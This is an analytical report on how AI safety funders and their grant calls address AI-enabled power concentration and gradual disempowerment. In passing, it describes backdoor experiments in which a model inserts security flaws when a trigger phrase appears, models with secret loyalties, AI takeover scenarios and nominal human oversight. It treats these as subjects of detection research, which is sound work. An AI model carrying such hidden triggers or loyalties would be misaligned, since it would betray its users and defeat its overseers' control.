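| Model transparency | 7 | Reading a hidden loyalty from a model's internal activity |
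| Trust from first principles | 2 | Estimating how likely a model is to misbehave in rare situations |
| Other approaches | 2 | General research on the risks from powerful AI |

Research on backdoors, one of the favourites, shows how close the two subjects can be. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. In a typical experiment, researchers train a model to write sound code unless the prompt contains a certain phrase, in which case it inserts a security flaw. They then give the model ordinary safety training and check whether the flaw still appears. The same experiment would test for a secret loyalty if the trigger were a decision that affected the company's chief executive and the hidden behaviour were to favour him.

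But Open Philanthropy opened the call by describing misaligned systems as ones that might pursue "goals that no one gave them". A model with a secret loyalty has a goal that somebody gave it. Open Philanthropy also argued that it would be essential for AI with influence in the economy, government or military to remain under human control. In the case of the president with the obedient army, the weapons remain under human control throughout, and they are dangerous because of that control.

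The call was a poor fit for papers like *Gradual Disempowerment*. That paper is an argument about society and reports no experiments on AI models, so it would probably have fallen under "conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI", one of the three areas for which Open Philanthropy set a high bar. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list was biased towards subjects its evaluators knew, and did not present it as a ranking by importance.

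Another Open Philanthropy call, for training programmes, events and media about AI risk, was broader. Its list of fields includes alignment, governance, information security and the economics of AI. Its hypothetical projects include a workshop on governing AI-driven explosive growth and a book on how transformative AI would affect society. Either could have covered disempowerment, but Open Philanthropy named neither power concentration nor gradual disempowerment. The only risk it built an example around was misalignment, as the subject of a documentary series.

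### The chief executive's letter

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote in his yearly letter in March 2026 that the organisation was spreading its bets on AI and supporting work that seemed "robustly good across many different futures". That standard would favour audits for hidden goals, which guard against both rogue AI and executives plotting to seize power, over methods that only make AI more obedient. Berger did not apply the standard to particular risks, and he did not mention power concentration or gradual disempowerment.

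He said that AI had progressed faster than he expected, and that Coefficient Giving's leaders were giving more attention to the possibility that the most important changes would come soon. Claire Zabel, a long-serving staff member, was building a team to prepare for that.

Berger also reported that some of the longest-serving staff working on big-picture AI strategy had left in 2025, including Davidson, Cotra and Carlsmith. He was sorry to lose them but pleased that outside research organisations such as Forethought and METR could employ such people, and said Coefficient Giving could support this work in some cases. Even so, he felt a growing need for researchers inside the organisation who could turn big-picture work into grantmaking strategy. For example, he saw a large gap between a good theoretical paper on using AI labour for safety and a funding plan. In a footnote, he described rebuilding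 an AI research team as a potential priority for 2026.

When Davidson left, Coefficient Giving lost one of the people best placed to write such a plan for AI-enabled coups. Berger didn't say that Davidson left over a disagreement about this risk, and the departure doesn't show that his former colleagues cared less about it afterwards. But Berger's account helps explain how a funder could know the research well and still have no programme based on it.

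Berger also wrote in the letter that helping to create organisations takes far more staff time per dollar than giving more to existing ones, though it can achieve more later. This matters more for a new field like power concentration, which has few organisations that can absorb a larger grant, than for misalignment research, which already has many. Coefficient Giving planned to put long-term growth ahead of immediate giving where they conflicted, so its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

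### Later in 2026

In April 2026, George Rosenfeld wrote *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* to explain to his family and friends why the current course of AI worried him. Rosenfeld is a deputy director at Coefficient Giving, where his part of the organisation covers its AI fund. Coefficient Giving published the letter on its own site in May because it wanted more people to have such conversations, but labelled it personal. Rosenfeld also shared the letter with the effective altruism community in *A personal letter on transformative AI*, adding that he did not consider himself an expert and that readers should not treat his specific claims as independent evidence. The letter shows what one senior employee thinks and that his employer was happy to be associated with it, but it does not commit Coefficient Giving to any spending.

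Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), a notice to its researchers, describes a new call in June from Coefficient Giving, which plans to allocate $10 million to $30 million to work on global health and wellbeing in a world transformed by AI. The subjects include how poorer countries could adapt when AI disrupts their labour markets. The economic part of gradual disempowerment also begins with job losses, so some of the grants could be related to that risk. But the stated aim is to prepare for AI's wider effects on health, the economy and policy. A project could meet that aim by helping people find new incomes, without addressing whether they would keep any influence over their governments.

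The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026 because its managers wanted to do other things. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million in total. EA Funds, which housed it, launched the Transformative AI Fund in its place and described the new fund's main focus as technical safety and AI governance, "including post-AGI governance". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, so post-AGI governance is about how to run a society that has such systems. The phrase could cover nearly everything about both power concentration and gradual disempowerment. It could also mean the legal rights of AI systems, or who owns resources in space.

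EA Funds did not explain the phrase further in the launch post, and the fund's own page, *Transformative AI Fund*, describes the fund's focus areas without using it. On that page, the fund welcomes work on "flourishing futures" and artificial sentience as well as catastrophic risks. The fund began with about $1 million and typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000. It could pay for a few researchers' early work on power concentration, but not for a large organisation.

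The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has much more money. In its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, it committed at least $1 billion over the following year to medical research, jobs and the economy, "AI resilience" and other programmes. That is about as much as Coefficient Giving directed to all its causes in 2025. According to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, the AI resilience programme covers harms that arise from more capable AI, and its initial focus includes the effects on children and young people. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that the programme would also cover biological threats and the safety of AI models, including independent testing and research on how to prevent or detect safety problems.

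None of those subjects is power concentration, but independent testers could look for secret loyalties among other faults. The foundation would then be paying people to check whether models from the company it controls secretly served that company's executives. The results would be worth little unless the testers were truly independent. The foundation's programme on jobs is closer to gradual disempowerment. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who runs the resilience programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the hope is to understand and shape what work and prosperity will mean to future generations. Kulveit and colleagues, however, worry that people could lose their influence even while they were getting richer.

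### How much to read into silence

Whether a risk's absence means anything depends on what else the document contains.

| Document | Power concentration | Gradual disempowerment | What it names instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund's scope | Absent | Absent | AI with the wrong goals, pandemics, nuclear conflict |
| Governance call, 2024 to 2026 | Implied in a footnote | Implied in a footnote | AI takeover, weapons of mass destruction, rapid disruption |
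| Technical call, 2025 | Not among the areas | Not among the areas | Several forms of misalignment |
| Chief executive's letter, 2026 | Absent | Absent | No AI risk in any detail |
| Transformative AI Fund's launch, 2026 | Perhaps within "post-AGI governance" | Perhaps within "post-AGI governance" | Technical safety, governance, digital sentience |

Berger's letter does not describe power concentration, but this is weak evidence about the funder's priorities. The letter also covers malaria, housing and farm animals, and it does not describe misalignment either, although Coefficient Giving spends heavily on it. The footnote in the governance call, which also leaves out power concentration, is better evidence because it is a short list of extreme risks. A funder that ranked power concentration among the gravest would probably have included it.

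Leaving power concentration out of a short list of extreme risks is stronger evidence that a funder doesn't give it high priority than leaving it out of a general letter. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a funder gives power concentration high priority. Suppose also that the funder's chief executive would leave the risk out of a general letter 60% of the time if it were a high priority and 95% of the time if it weren't. A letter that omits the risk should then lower the reader's estimate from 30% to about 21%. If the corresponding figures for a short list of extreme risks were 10% and 95%, an omission from the list should lower the estimate from 30% to about 4%.

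Even the footnote is evidence only of Open Philanthropy's views at the time of writing. In 2024 researchers had not yet published the detailed accounts of AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment, so an omission then is weak evidence of what the staff believe in 2026. An omission from the technical call is also weak evidence, because much of the work on power concentration is about law and institutions. A funder that cared a great deal about that work might still leave it out of a call addressed to machine learning researchers.

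Staff writing cannot fill these gaps. Open Philanthropy said when introducing its guide that it had no "institutional view" on AI and that its programme staff often disagreed with one another. So neither Davidson's research on coups nor Rosenfeld's letter can be taken as the position of Davidson's former employer. The calls do show a funder's own position, because in them it tells applicants what it will pay for. Whether or not every employee agreed, Open Philanthropy took a position when it wrote that two misalignment scenarios particularly concerned it and planned to spend $40 million on research areas chosen with them in mind.

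A donor may also name a risk in its documents without funding work on it. In *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything*, an applicant complained that the fund invited work on nuclear conflict and other catastrophic risks, but that AI and biological risks were the only ones it seemed to have funded work on in recent years. The applicant and several people they knew had submitted proposals on other risks, so a lack of applications did not seem to be the reason. In the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a representative of the departing managers acknowledged that the fund had a broad remit but had come to focus mostly on AI risk.

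## Calls for proposals devoted to power concentration

Two donors have published open calls devoted to power concentration, the Future of Life Institute in 2024 and Longview Philanthropy in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has instead set up tracks for fairness and freedom within its rounds. No funder appears to have published a call devoted to gradual disempowerment, although several have invited work that touches on it.

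### The Future of Life Institute's call, 2024

The earlier call, the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, is probably the $4 million programme Hadshar meant when she said she knew of only one public grant round. The institute offered between $1 million and $4 million in total, depending on the quality of the applications, and expected projects to cost $100,000 to $500,000 each. Academics and non-profit organisations could apply for projects of up to three years. The institute planned reviews starting on 30 July and 31 October 2024, and eventually funded 13 projects.

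The institute defined power broadly. It could mean owning or being able to exploit a decisive share of the world's money, labour or materials. It could also mean holding political authority, or controlling what people pay attention to, including the algorithms that choose their news. By this definition, a media company could become dangerously powerful without having an army or seeking to govern.

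The institute worried about two futures in which people were in charge. In one, governments used AI to surveil people constantly and manipulate online debate until democracy collapsed. In the other, AI companies became monopolies more powerful than elected governments, and whole industries came to depend on them. The institute also described a future with no human in charge, in which superintelligent AI took over existing systems and kept gathering power for its own objectives.

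Its suggested topics were mostly about building alternatives to corporate AI. One was "public AI", developed outside the usual corporate model and with more public control. Another was AI assistants loyal to individual users, as a counterweight to the companies. The institute also wanted research on how to decentralise the governance of AI without letting high-risk systems spread, and on how to redistribute income by means other than taxation once human labour is no longer valued. It also suggested legal action against abuses of power in the AI industry, new ways of finding out what the public wants, and ways to persuade enough people to adopt decentralised tools to make a difference.

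The institute discouraged five sorts of proposal:

- projects that dismissed the rapid growth of AI's abilities, the need for advanced AI to be safe, or technical facts such as how easily users can remove a model's safeguards
- projects that only strengthened existing defences against concentrated power, without addressing what AI changes
- projects that treated "democratization" as just making AI widely available
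- projects likely to transfer power to AI systems instead of people, even if no central authority ran those systems
- projects in which AI was neither a cause of the problem nor part of the solution

A plan to give every public library a free copy of a powerful model would therefore have been a weak application, with less chance of funding than a plan for library users to decide together how a publicly owned model should behave. The institute took a similar view of open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. It thought open models might make some companies less dependent on others, but pointed out that the largest technology companies had grown enormous even though most of their core products had open-source alternatives.

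### Longview's call, 2026

Longview Philanthropy set a deadline of 2 July 2026 and expected to make grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year, typically for 6 to 18 months. Separate career funding would pay individuals to move into the field, usually for about three months. Longview said it had no detailed forecasts of how power might become concentrated, but thought hard-to-reverse steps could plausibly happen within five years.

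Longview described three ways in which control of AI could become control of nearly everything else, all closely following *AI-Enabled Coups*. The first, which Longview calls coalition substitution and institutional capture, is the loss of the soldiers, judges and officials who could refuse an order. The second is exclusive access, which in Longview's version includes control of the most important places where AI is used, such as the military, the courts and global markets. The third is a model with a singular loyalty, open or secret, that obeys the law only when doing so serves one person or small group.

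Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar treat open loyalty to one leader separately from secret loyalties. Longview groups the two kinds of loyalty together and treats the loss of human staff as a separate mechanism. This is a useful change because the staff can disappear without anyone planning a coup. A government might automate its tax office and police to save money, and a president elected ten years later might find nobody left to refuse an order.

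Longview's twelve priority areas fall into five groups:

| Group | Priority areas | Example of work Longview suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | Foundational research; situation monitoring | Using public sources to track dealings between governments and AI developers |
| AI systems and their developers | AI integrity and secret loyalties; company policies; law-following AI | Methods for detecting secret loyalties |
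| Government and armed force | Oversight of AI in government; autonomous weapons; mass surveillance | Chains of command that avoid overly central control of weapons |
| Economy, citizens and computing power | Political economy; AI tools for citizens; building computing capacity in democracies | New systems of tax and redistribution |
| The field itself | Field-building | Training programmes, conferences and books |

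Several of these areas match recommendations in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Longview has no separate area for the paper's proposal that developers share their best AI with outsiders, but it would fund AI tools that give journalists, judges and legislative staff the equivalent of an expert research team. These tools would help them keep up with a government or company that used AI heavily, unless that government or company kept much better models for itself.

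Longview invited proposals on how law-following AI should handle orders that look valid but that it expects a court to strike down later. Longview left this question open, and it is as much legal as technical. For example, a president might declare an emergency and order AI systems to freeze an opposition party's bank accounts. If the AI obeys every order that looks valid, the president needs only a plausible legal justification. If it refuses whenever it expects a court to object, it acts as a judge without having been appointed as one, and it may be wrong about how the court would rule.

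Some defences against concentrated power could also help to concentrate it. To detect tampering, Longview suggests computing a digital fingerprint of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and comparing it with an entry in an independent registry. The fingerprints won't match if somebody has altered the model since it was registered. This check would miss a loyalty that was there from the start, so Longview also suggests keeping logs of the training data and process. But a government with access to these records could use them to control who trains AI models and how. Longview told applicants to consider that danger carefully.

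The area on computing capacity has a similar difficulty. Longview wants the computing power behind advanced AI to be spread across allied democracies, and those democracies to stay well ahead of authoritarian rivals. If both happened, a few governments would have a large advantage over the rest of the world, and one of them might later become authoritarian. Longview's only examples of work in this area were research and analysis, so a grant would more likely pay for a study of this risk than for a data centre.

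For its career funding, Longview describes ten kinds of applicants it would be excited about, including economists, lawyers, investigative journalists, and former military and intelligence officers. The list gives some idea of whom Longview thinks the field lacks. Only one of the ten descriptions is specifically for technical AI researchers, although computer scientists could also apply under two academic ones. A fund for misalignment research would probably have listed mostly technical researchers.

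### How the two calls differ

| | Future of Life Institute, 2024 | Longview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $1 million to $4 million | Not published |
| Expected grant | $100,000 to $500,000 per project | $100,000 to $2 million per year |
| Length | Up to three years, renewed yearly | Usually 6 to 18 months |
| Who could apply | Academics and non-profits | Also companies and individuals |
| Written proposal | Up to eight pages | 300 words |

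Longview designed its round for speed. It wanted projects that would produce something useful within months, and it asked for short proposals, which are quicker to write and assess. The Future of Life Institute sent applications to outside experts for confidential review, as a scientific funding agency would. Longview also opened its round to companies, which matters because some of the remedies proposed in this field are products. Workshop Labs, the company Drago co-founded, would in principle have been eligible for a grant from Longview but not from the institute. Longview would have required it to make whatever it produced with the grant free to the public.

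The institute's call is closer to older worries about corporate monopoly, while Longview's is closer to the fear of a takeover. A researcher who wanted to stop three companies from dominating the market for AI assistants could have applied to the institute with little explanation, but would have had to show Longview how that dominance could lead to lasting control over everyone else. Longview asked applicants not to focus on existing inequalities or on technology policy in general.

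Longview was more permissive, though, about work that merely reinforced existing checks on power. The Future of Life Institute discouraged such work, but Longview was willing to fund it if the applicant could explain how it would help against AI-enabled concentration, since many checks and balances apply whatever technology a ruler uses. For example, a project to give legislative committees more investigators could have qualified even if the investigators never worked with an AI system. Longview seems right, because a court that can make a president obey it is useful against a coup with or without AI, and a rule that favours novelty would steer money away from strengthening such courts.

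The two funders' views on loyalty are mostly compatible, though they sound opposed. The institute wanted AI assistants that were loyal to individuals, while Longview was worried about models with a singular loyalty. An assistant that negotiates hard for its user but refuses to break the law does not have a singular loyalty in Longview's sense. It also matters how many people have a loyal assistant. If a hundred million citizens each have an assistant that serves them, their interests check one another, but a single model that runs a hundred government departments for one person faces no such check.

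Longview asked for proposals that "focus tightly" on extreme power concentration "rather than adjacent issues like AI safety". Longview also funds AI safety, and this instruction is good evidence that it regards power concentration as a separate problem. It still told applicants to consider whether their work could make other extreme risks worse, and gave power-seeking AI systems as an example.

In practice, the boundary may depend partly on how applicants describe their work. A team that searches AI models for hidden goals could propose nearly the same experiments to Longview and to a misalignment funder, so Longview might pay for some research that other AI safety donors would have funded anyway.

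### What came of Longview's round

As of early October 2026, three months after the deadline, Longview does not appear to have published a total budget for the round, the number of applications or any awards. It planned to assess proposals as they arrived, so it may already have made some grants.

Longview gave no budget for the programme, so outsiders can only guess at its size. If it made a single one-year grant of its usual size in each of its twelve areas, the total would be between $1.2 million and $24 million. The Future of Life Institute offered at most $4 million. Applicants to Coefficient Giving's $40 million technical safety call in 2025 had a much better idea of what was available, and Coefficient Giving told them it could spend "substantially more" if the proposals were good enough.

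Longview may never publish a complete list of awards. It runs at least one AI fund privately. That fund supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, and Longview offers the fund's disbursement report to people considering a gift of more than $100,000. Longview has not specified in its power concentration call which donors or funds would pay for the grants, but if it handles them the same way, the public will probably learn about them mostly from the recipients.

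### Where the two calls touch on gradual disempowerment

The Future of Life Institute wrote its call some months before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper on gradual disempowerment, so it could hardly have used the term as they define it. The institute did mention "near-total disempowerment", but it meant uncontrolled superintelligence that might take over rapidly, which is the familiar fear of misalignment. Its closest reference to gradual disempowerment is a warning that automated decisions could undermine people's control over their own lives. The institute also feared that most people would become economically irrelevant and politically powerless, but it expected a particular group to gain at their expense.

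The institute's refusal to fund projects that shift power from people to AI systems would guard more directly against gradual disempowerment. Suppose a housing cooperative wanted to have AI agents vote for its members on repairs and rents. The plan would not concentrate power in human hands, because no company or official would gain control. It might still fail the institute's test, because members could stop keeping track of the decisions and after a few years be unable to make them themselves again. Longview invited work on AI "delegates" that faithfully represent citizens. These might protect against disempowerment or ease people into it, depending on how much attention people kept paying.

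The part of Longview's call for proposals closest to gradual disempowerment was its area on political economy, which covers falling wages, mass unemployment and the "intelligence resource curse". But Longview worries that a society which handles these changes badly will find it harder to resist a despot, whereas gradual disempowerment can happen without one.

This difference could affect which studies get funded. A proposal from an economist to measure whether governments pay less attention to voters as they collect less tax on wages would suit Longview well. But a sociologist who wanted to test Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture would struggle to show Longview which small group stood to gain control.

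### Foresight's call on keeping people in control

The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, which closes on 31 October 2026, comes closer to the subject. One of the three areas in its section on coordination and accountability is "Human Empowerment", which covers how people can stay in control as they delegate more to AI.

Foresight suggests that human control may be worth keeping in three cases: where it demonstrably improves the results, where it matters in itself (for example, because citizens are entitled to challenge a decision), and where giving it up would be irreversible. Elsewhere, insisting on it might only waste the benefits of AI. Foresight wants to fund evidence, decision rules and working tools that separate these cases.

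Foresight also wants ways to detect and repair oversight that exists only on paper. For example, an official who had to review 400 AI decisions on welfare claims in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, without a break, and would soon approve nearly all of them. Her office could truthfully report that a human signs off on every claim, although the AI would in effect be deciding them. An investigator could test this by slipping in claims with obvious errors and counting how many she catches.

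But deciding case by case may miss the problem that most concerns Kulveit and colleagues. Suppose a welfare office employs 100 caseworkers and replaces ten of them with AI each year because the AI makes fewer mistakes. In the first year the change is easy to reverse, since 90 experienced people remain to train new staff. Each step looks sensible on its own, but by the tenth year nobody remembers how to do the work, and the office could not take control back if it wanted to. A rule that assessed each replacement separately would probably approve them all. Foresight's concern with irreversible decisions would cover this danger if a researcher applied it to the whole sequence.

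Foresight's grants under this call are small, typically $30,000 to $100,000, and it makes smaller grants for human empowerment than for most of its other areas. Longview, by comparison, usually gives at least $100,000 for a single year. Foresight also judges applications partly on how much they reduce existential risks from AI and whether they can show concrete results within one to three years. It strongly prefers applicants who will spend time in person at its Nodes, where its grantees work together. These criteria would poorly suit a university economist who wanted to follow several governments for a decade.

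The other two areas have more to do with power concentration. Foresight wants ways for AI agents and people to monitor one another without a central authority, because it thinks putting all alignment and oversight in one institution creates risks of its own. It also wants to develop insurance for AI companies. Most knowledge about dangerous models now comes from what the companies choose to report, and Foresight worries that governments may step in with just as little transparency. An insurer would have reason to inspect a company, since it would lose money if it underestimated the risk. Foresight concedes that insurance could not cover the worst catastrophes, because the damage would be more than any insurer could pay.

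Funders can use the word "disempowerment" loosely. Foresight's *Request for Proposals: Multi-Agent Security* lists a past grant for AI agents with better cooperative abilities and "reduced disempowerment behaviors". That project was about how individual agents treat others, a much narrower question than whether people can still influence their economy and government.

### Other calls of 2025 and 2026

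The largest related call came from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on how AI systems can cooperate, and four partners. In June 2026, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* announced up to $10 million for research on the dangers of many AI agents interacting. The partners include ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, and Google's charitable arm. Research teams could apply for up to $1 million each, and the funders expect to choose the winners in autumn 2026.

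Schmidt Sciences' research agenda, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, includes one possibility that resembles gradual disempowerment. The funders want tests of whether groups of agents develop dangerous abilities that no single agent has, such as "accumulating resources and influence at the collective level". A good experiment on the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument would be to simulate a market in which agents buy and sell for different companies, and measure how much of the spending people still direct after a year of trading.

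But most of the agenda is about collusion, cascading failures and the technical systems that let agents identify and trust one another. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if agents didn't collude, failures didn't cascade and those systems worked. The call is also a poor fit for research on political remedies. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a guide for applicants from the Cooperative AI Foundation, excludes research whose outcomes focus on advocating particular policies or laws.

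The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 call for proposals, *Research Grants 2025*, described AI tools for collective decision-making as an example of large-scale benefit, because they could give very large populations a deeper role in democracy. Such tools might help people keep their influence, but the foundation gave highest priority to understanding and measuring the abilities and tendencies that affect whether AI systems cooperate. Its previous grants ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median near £150,000.

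Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has invited work on several parts of the problem. *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, its call for research on the wider social effects of AI, listed changes in the labour market among possible subjects. The institute received more than 300 applications and, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*, made 20 awards of up to £200,000, or at most £4 million in total. The funded subjects also included healthcare, transport and financial markets.

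In March 2025 the institute opened another programme, the Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to AI Security Institute's *Grants*. ResearchConnect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists the fund's priorities as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Under societal resilience, the institute plans to study whether people are relying too heavily on AI and whether labour market changes threaten economic stability, according to AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*. In a separate programme on human influence, it worries that people who delegate more decisions to AI could become easier to manipulate and lose some of their autonomy.

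All of this could produce evidence about gradual disempowerment. If researchers recorded every year which decisions companies and public offices had handed to AI, they would have much of the data that Kulveit and colleagues want. However, the institute's stated aim is to keep society stable and resilient. A country could meet that aim, with steady employment, reliable hospitals and calm markets, while its citizens had less and less say in how it was run.

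The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which offered up to £1 million per project, had a narrower scope. The institute limited it to risks from misaligned AI systems (*Our priority research areas*), so research on what happens when AI does as its owner wishes would not have qualified. The project is now closed, and the institute said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants (*The Alignment Project*).

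## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's fairness and freedom tracks

Since 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has let applicants mark their proposals as serving freedom, fairness or both, and has appointed a separate panel of evaluators for each value. It has never asked for proposals on power concentration by name. In 2025, applications with at least one of these marks received $15.42 million, or 45% of the round. Work on coups, autocratic capture or gradual disempowerment seems to have received much less.

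### How opinions become grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes itself as a website that organises material for donors, and not as a grantmaker. The money in these rounds is Jaan Tallinn's. A round follows a procedure that the fund calls the S-Process, short for "simulation process":

1. An organisation applies, and one of several "speculators" trusted by Tallinn or the fund's advisers can approve a small grant straight away. Applicants generally need one of these early grants to enter the main competition.
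2. Twelve evaluators, called recommenders, read the applications and discuss them. Six sit on the Main Track and three each on the Freedom and Fairness Tracks.
3. Each recommender estimates how much good every further dollar would do at each organisation. A group's first $100,000 might hire a researcher it badly needs, and its fifth might only pay for a nicer office.
4. Tallinn makes similar estimates about the recommenders, which determine how much money each of them allocates.
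5. Software combines the estimates and proposes an amount for each organisation.
6. Tallinn makes final adjustments.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has served as a recommender four times. His *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* describes three or four meetings of three hours each, with reading and interviews in between. He explains the software's part in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), a post about a newer funding platform that uses the same procedure. He writes that participants take turns giving to whichever organisation they value most at that point.

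Suppose Tallinn lets two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each allocate $300,000. They score what an organisation's first, second and third $100,000 would achieve, whoever gives it.

| Applicant | Ana's scores | Ben's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Group that protects elections | 9, 5, 3 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Alignment laboratory | 6, 4, 2 | 10, 7, 4 |
| Charity for whistleblowers | 3, 1, 0 | 8, 3, 1 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the election group. Ben gives $100,000 to the laboratory. Ana then gives the election group another $100,000, which she rates at 5 points, and Ben gives $100,000 to the whistleblowers, which he rates at 8. On her last turn, Ana gives the laboratory its second $100,000 (4 points) rather than giving the election group its third (3 points), and Ben gives the laboratory its third. The laboratory ends up with $300,000, the election group with $200,000 and the whistleblowers with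 $100,000. If Tallinn trusted Ana more and gave her $400,000 and Ben $200,000, the election group would get $300,000 and the laboratory $200,000.

The election group does well even though Ben thinks it nearly worthless. The fund designed the process to favour organisations that at least one recommender is excited about. That should help newer causes, because a single convinced recommender can be enough. The fund's results also need careful reading, because if Ana sat on the Freedom Track, the $100,000 she gave to the alignment laboratory would appear as a Freedom recommendation.

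The real procedure has one more participant, an artificial recommender whose scores are the average of everybody else's.

### What the fund means by freedom and fairness

The fund introduced the tracks in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024), with a budget of $1 million to $3 million each. It has barely changed the definitions since. Its *S-Process Tracks*, updated in March 2026, still calls a society fair when "morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's life chances", and free when people can pursue their own goals without fearing arbitrary interference from those in power.

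The fund has separate tracks mostly because it thinks fairness now sounds left-wing and freedom right-wing, so evaluators who have to find a bipartisan consensus may neglect both. With a separate panel for each value, people who believe in that value will judge the applications. The fund says neither track exists to support left-wing or right-wing politics in general.

Both descriptions warn about concentrated power, but they cover the risks unevenly.

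| Risk | Freedom Track | Fairness Track |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme power concentration | Warns of "concentrations of authority" in governments, companies or elsewhere | Warns of wealth and power for "a privileged few"; one objective is to resist monopolies in advanced AI |
| AI-enabled coup | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Autocratic capture | Objectives on free speech, privacy and freedom of association | Only abuses of power that involve unfair discrimination |
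| Gradual disempowerment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The Freedom Track's remaining objective is to preserve self-governing territories, so that different places can try different rules for technology. Such territories would guard against the world government that Caplan feared, but a general could still seize one of them without affecting the others. A researcher could argue that testing AI models for secret loyalties protects freedom, although none of the track's objectives clearly covers that work.

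Most of the Fairness Track's objectives are about who benefits from AI and who is represented in decisions about it. A study of whether a hospital's software treats poor patients worse would fit the track well, but it would have little to do with anyone gaining lasting control over everyone else.

Gradual disempowerment fits neither track well. The fund defines freedom as protection from people who hold power, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that doesn't require anyone in particular to hold power. The fund also asks how AI could "empower the disempowered", but it means people who are already at a disadvantage.

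### What applicants claimed in 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks down its $34.33 million in recommended funding according to the values applicants said they were targeting.

| Marked by the applicant | Recommended | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $18.91 million | 55% |
| Both | $10.71 million | 31% |
| Fairness only | $3.6 million | 10% |
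| Freedom only | $1.11 million | 3% |

These shares almost certainly overstate how much went to work on power concentration, because applicants chose their own labels and had little reason to leave a box unmarked. Under the terms published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2025), every eligible application went to all three panels, so marking a box could only attract extra attention from the panel concerned. Applicants could also honestly mark both boxes, since the fund presents freedom and fairness as stepping stones towards reducing future risks to humanity, and nearly every AI safety group says it works to reduce such risks.

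Some applicants may have thought the whole round was about the two values. The University of Southern California's *Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) S-Process Grant* (2025) advertised the round to faculty and described its purpose as supporting projects that help advanced AI serve "fairness and freedom". A professor who read that would naturally have marked both.

Applications marked for both tracks received 69% of the money that went to marked applications. Some of this overlap must be real, because a group that helps citizens oversee government AI serves both fairness and freedom. But the fund set up two tracks because it expected different people to champion each value, so such a large overlap suggests that many applicants marked any track that might apply.

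The labels could also miss relevant work, since a group studying coups may have marked neither box. This probably matters less, because such a group would have had an obvious reason to mark the freedom box.

### Who received the money

The fund does not publish which values each applicant claimed, so outsiders can't list the organisations that claimed both. It does publish how much each panel recommended for each organisation. The grantees below include the round's largest, several that the two specialised panels favoured, and the research groups behind *Gradual Disempowerment* and *AI-Enabled Coups*.

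| Grantee, 2025 | Total | From Freedom panel | From Fairness panel | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | $361,000 | $0 | Forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $1,607,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | Warning that misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone |
| PIBBSS | $1,014,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | Bringing scientists from other fields into AI safety |
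| Centre for the Governance of AI | $756,000 | $7,000 | $318,000 | Research and training on AI policy |
| ACS Research | $706,000 | $689,000 | $0 | Alignment and how AI and society interact; Kulveit's group |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | $195,000 | $0 | $195,000 | Democratic ways of governing AI |
| Angelina Wang's laboratory, Cornell | $170,000 | $0 | $170,000 | Responsible AI, including bias |
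| Forethought | $103,000 | $6,000 | $17,000 | Preparing for rapid AI progress; Davidson's group |

The Freedom panel's biggest recommendation went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, probably the organisation most closely identified with the fear of misalignment. The institute received more than all the freedom-only applications combined, so it either marked both freedom and fairness or didn't mark freedom at all. The panel also recommended $213,000 for a project run by Less Death, a charity that wants people to live much longer.

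The fund's clearest success in supporting work on the newer risks is ACS Research. The fund recommended $64,000 for it in 2024 and eleven times as much in 2025, the year *Gradual Disempowerment* came out. The Freedom panel recommended nearly all of the increase, although its track's objectives don't mention gradual disempowerment. But $306,000 of the total was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay in full only if ACS raised $204,000 from others by the end of 2025. The fund also lists almost every grant as "general support", so ACS could spend the money on research unrelated to gradual disempowerment.

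Forethought did worse. The Freedom panel recommended just $6,000 for it, although its researchers had written the leading paper on AI-enabled coups. The panel may still have valued the research, since recommenders estimate the value of additional money and Forethought may already have had most of what it could use. Forethought and ACS together received 2.4% of the round.

The Freedom panel's total is also a poor measure of interest in power concentration. The panel allocated $13.99 million, though the fund had expected it to allocate $2 million to $4 million. Applications marked with freedom, alone or alongside fairness, received $11.82 million in total, so at least $2.17 million of the panel's money went to applicants who had not claimed to serve freedom. The fund says recommenders crossed track boundaries so often that the totals for each track are less meaningful.

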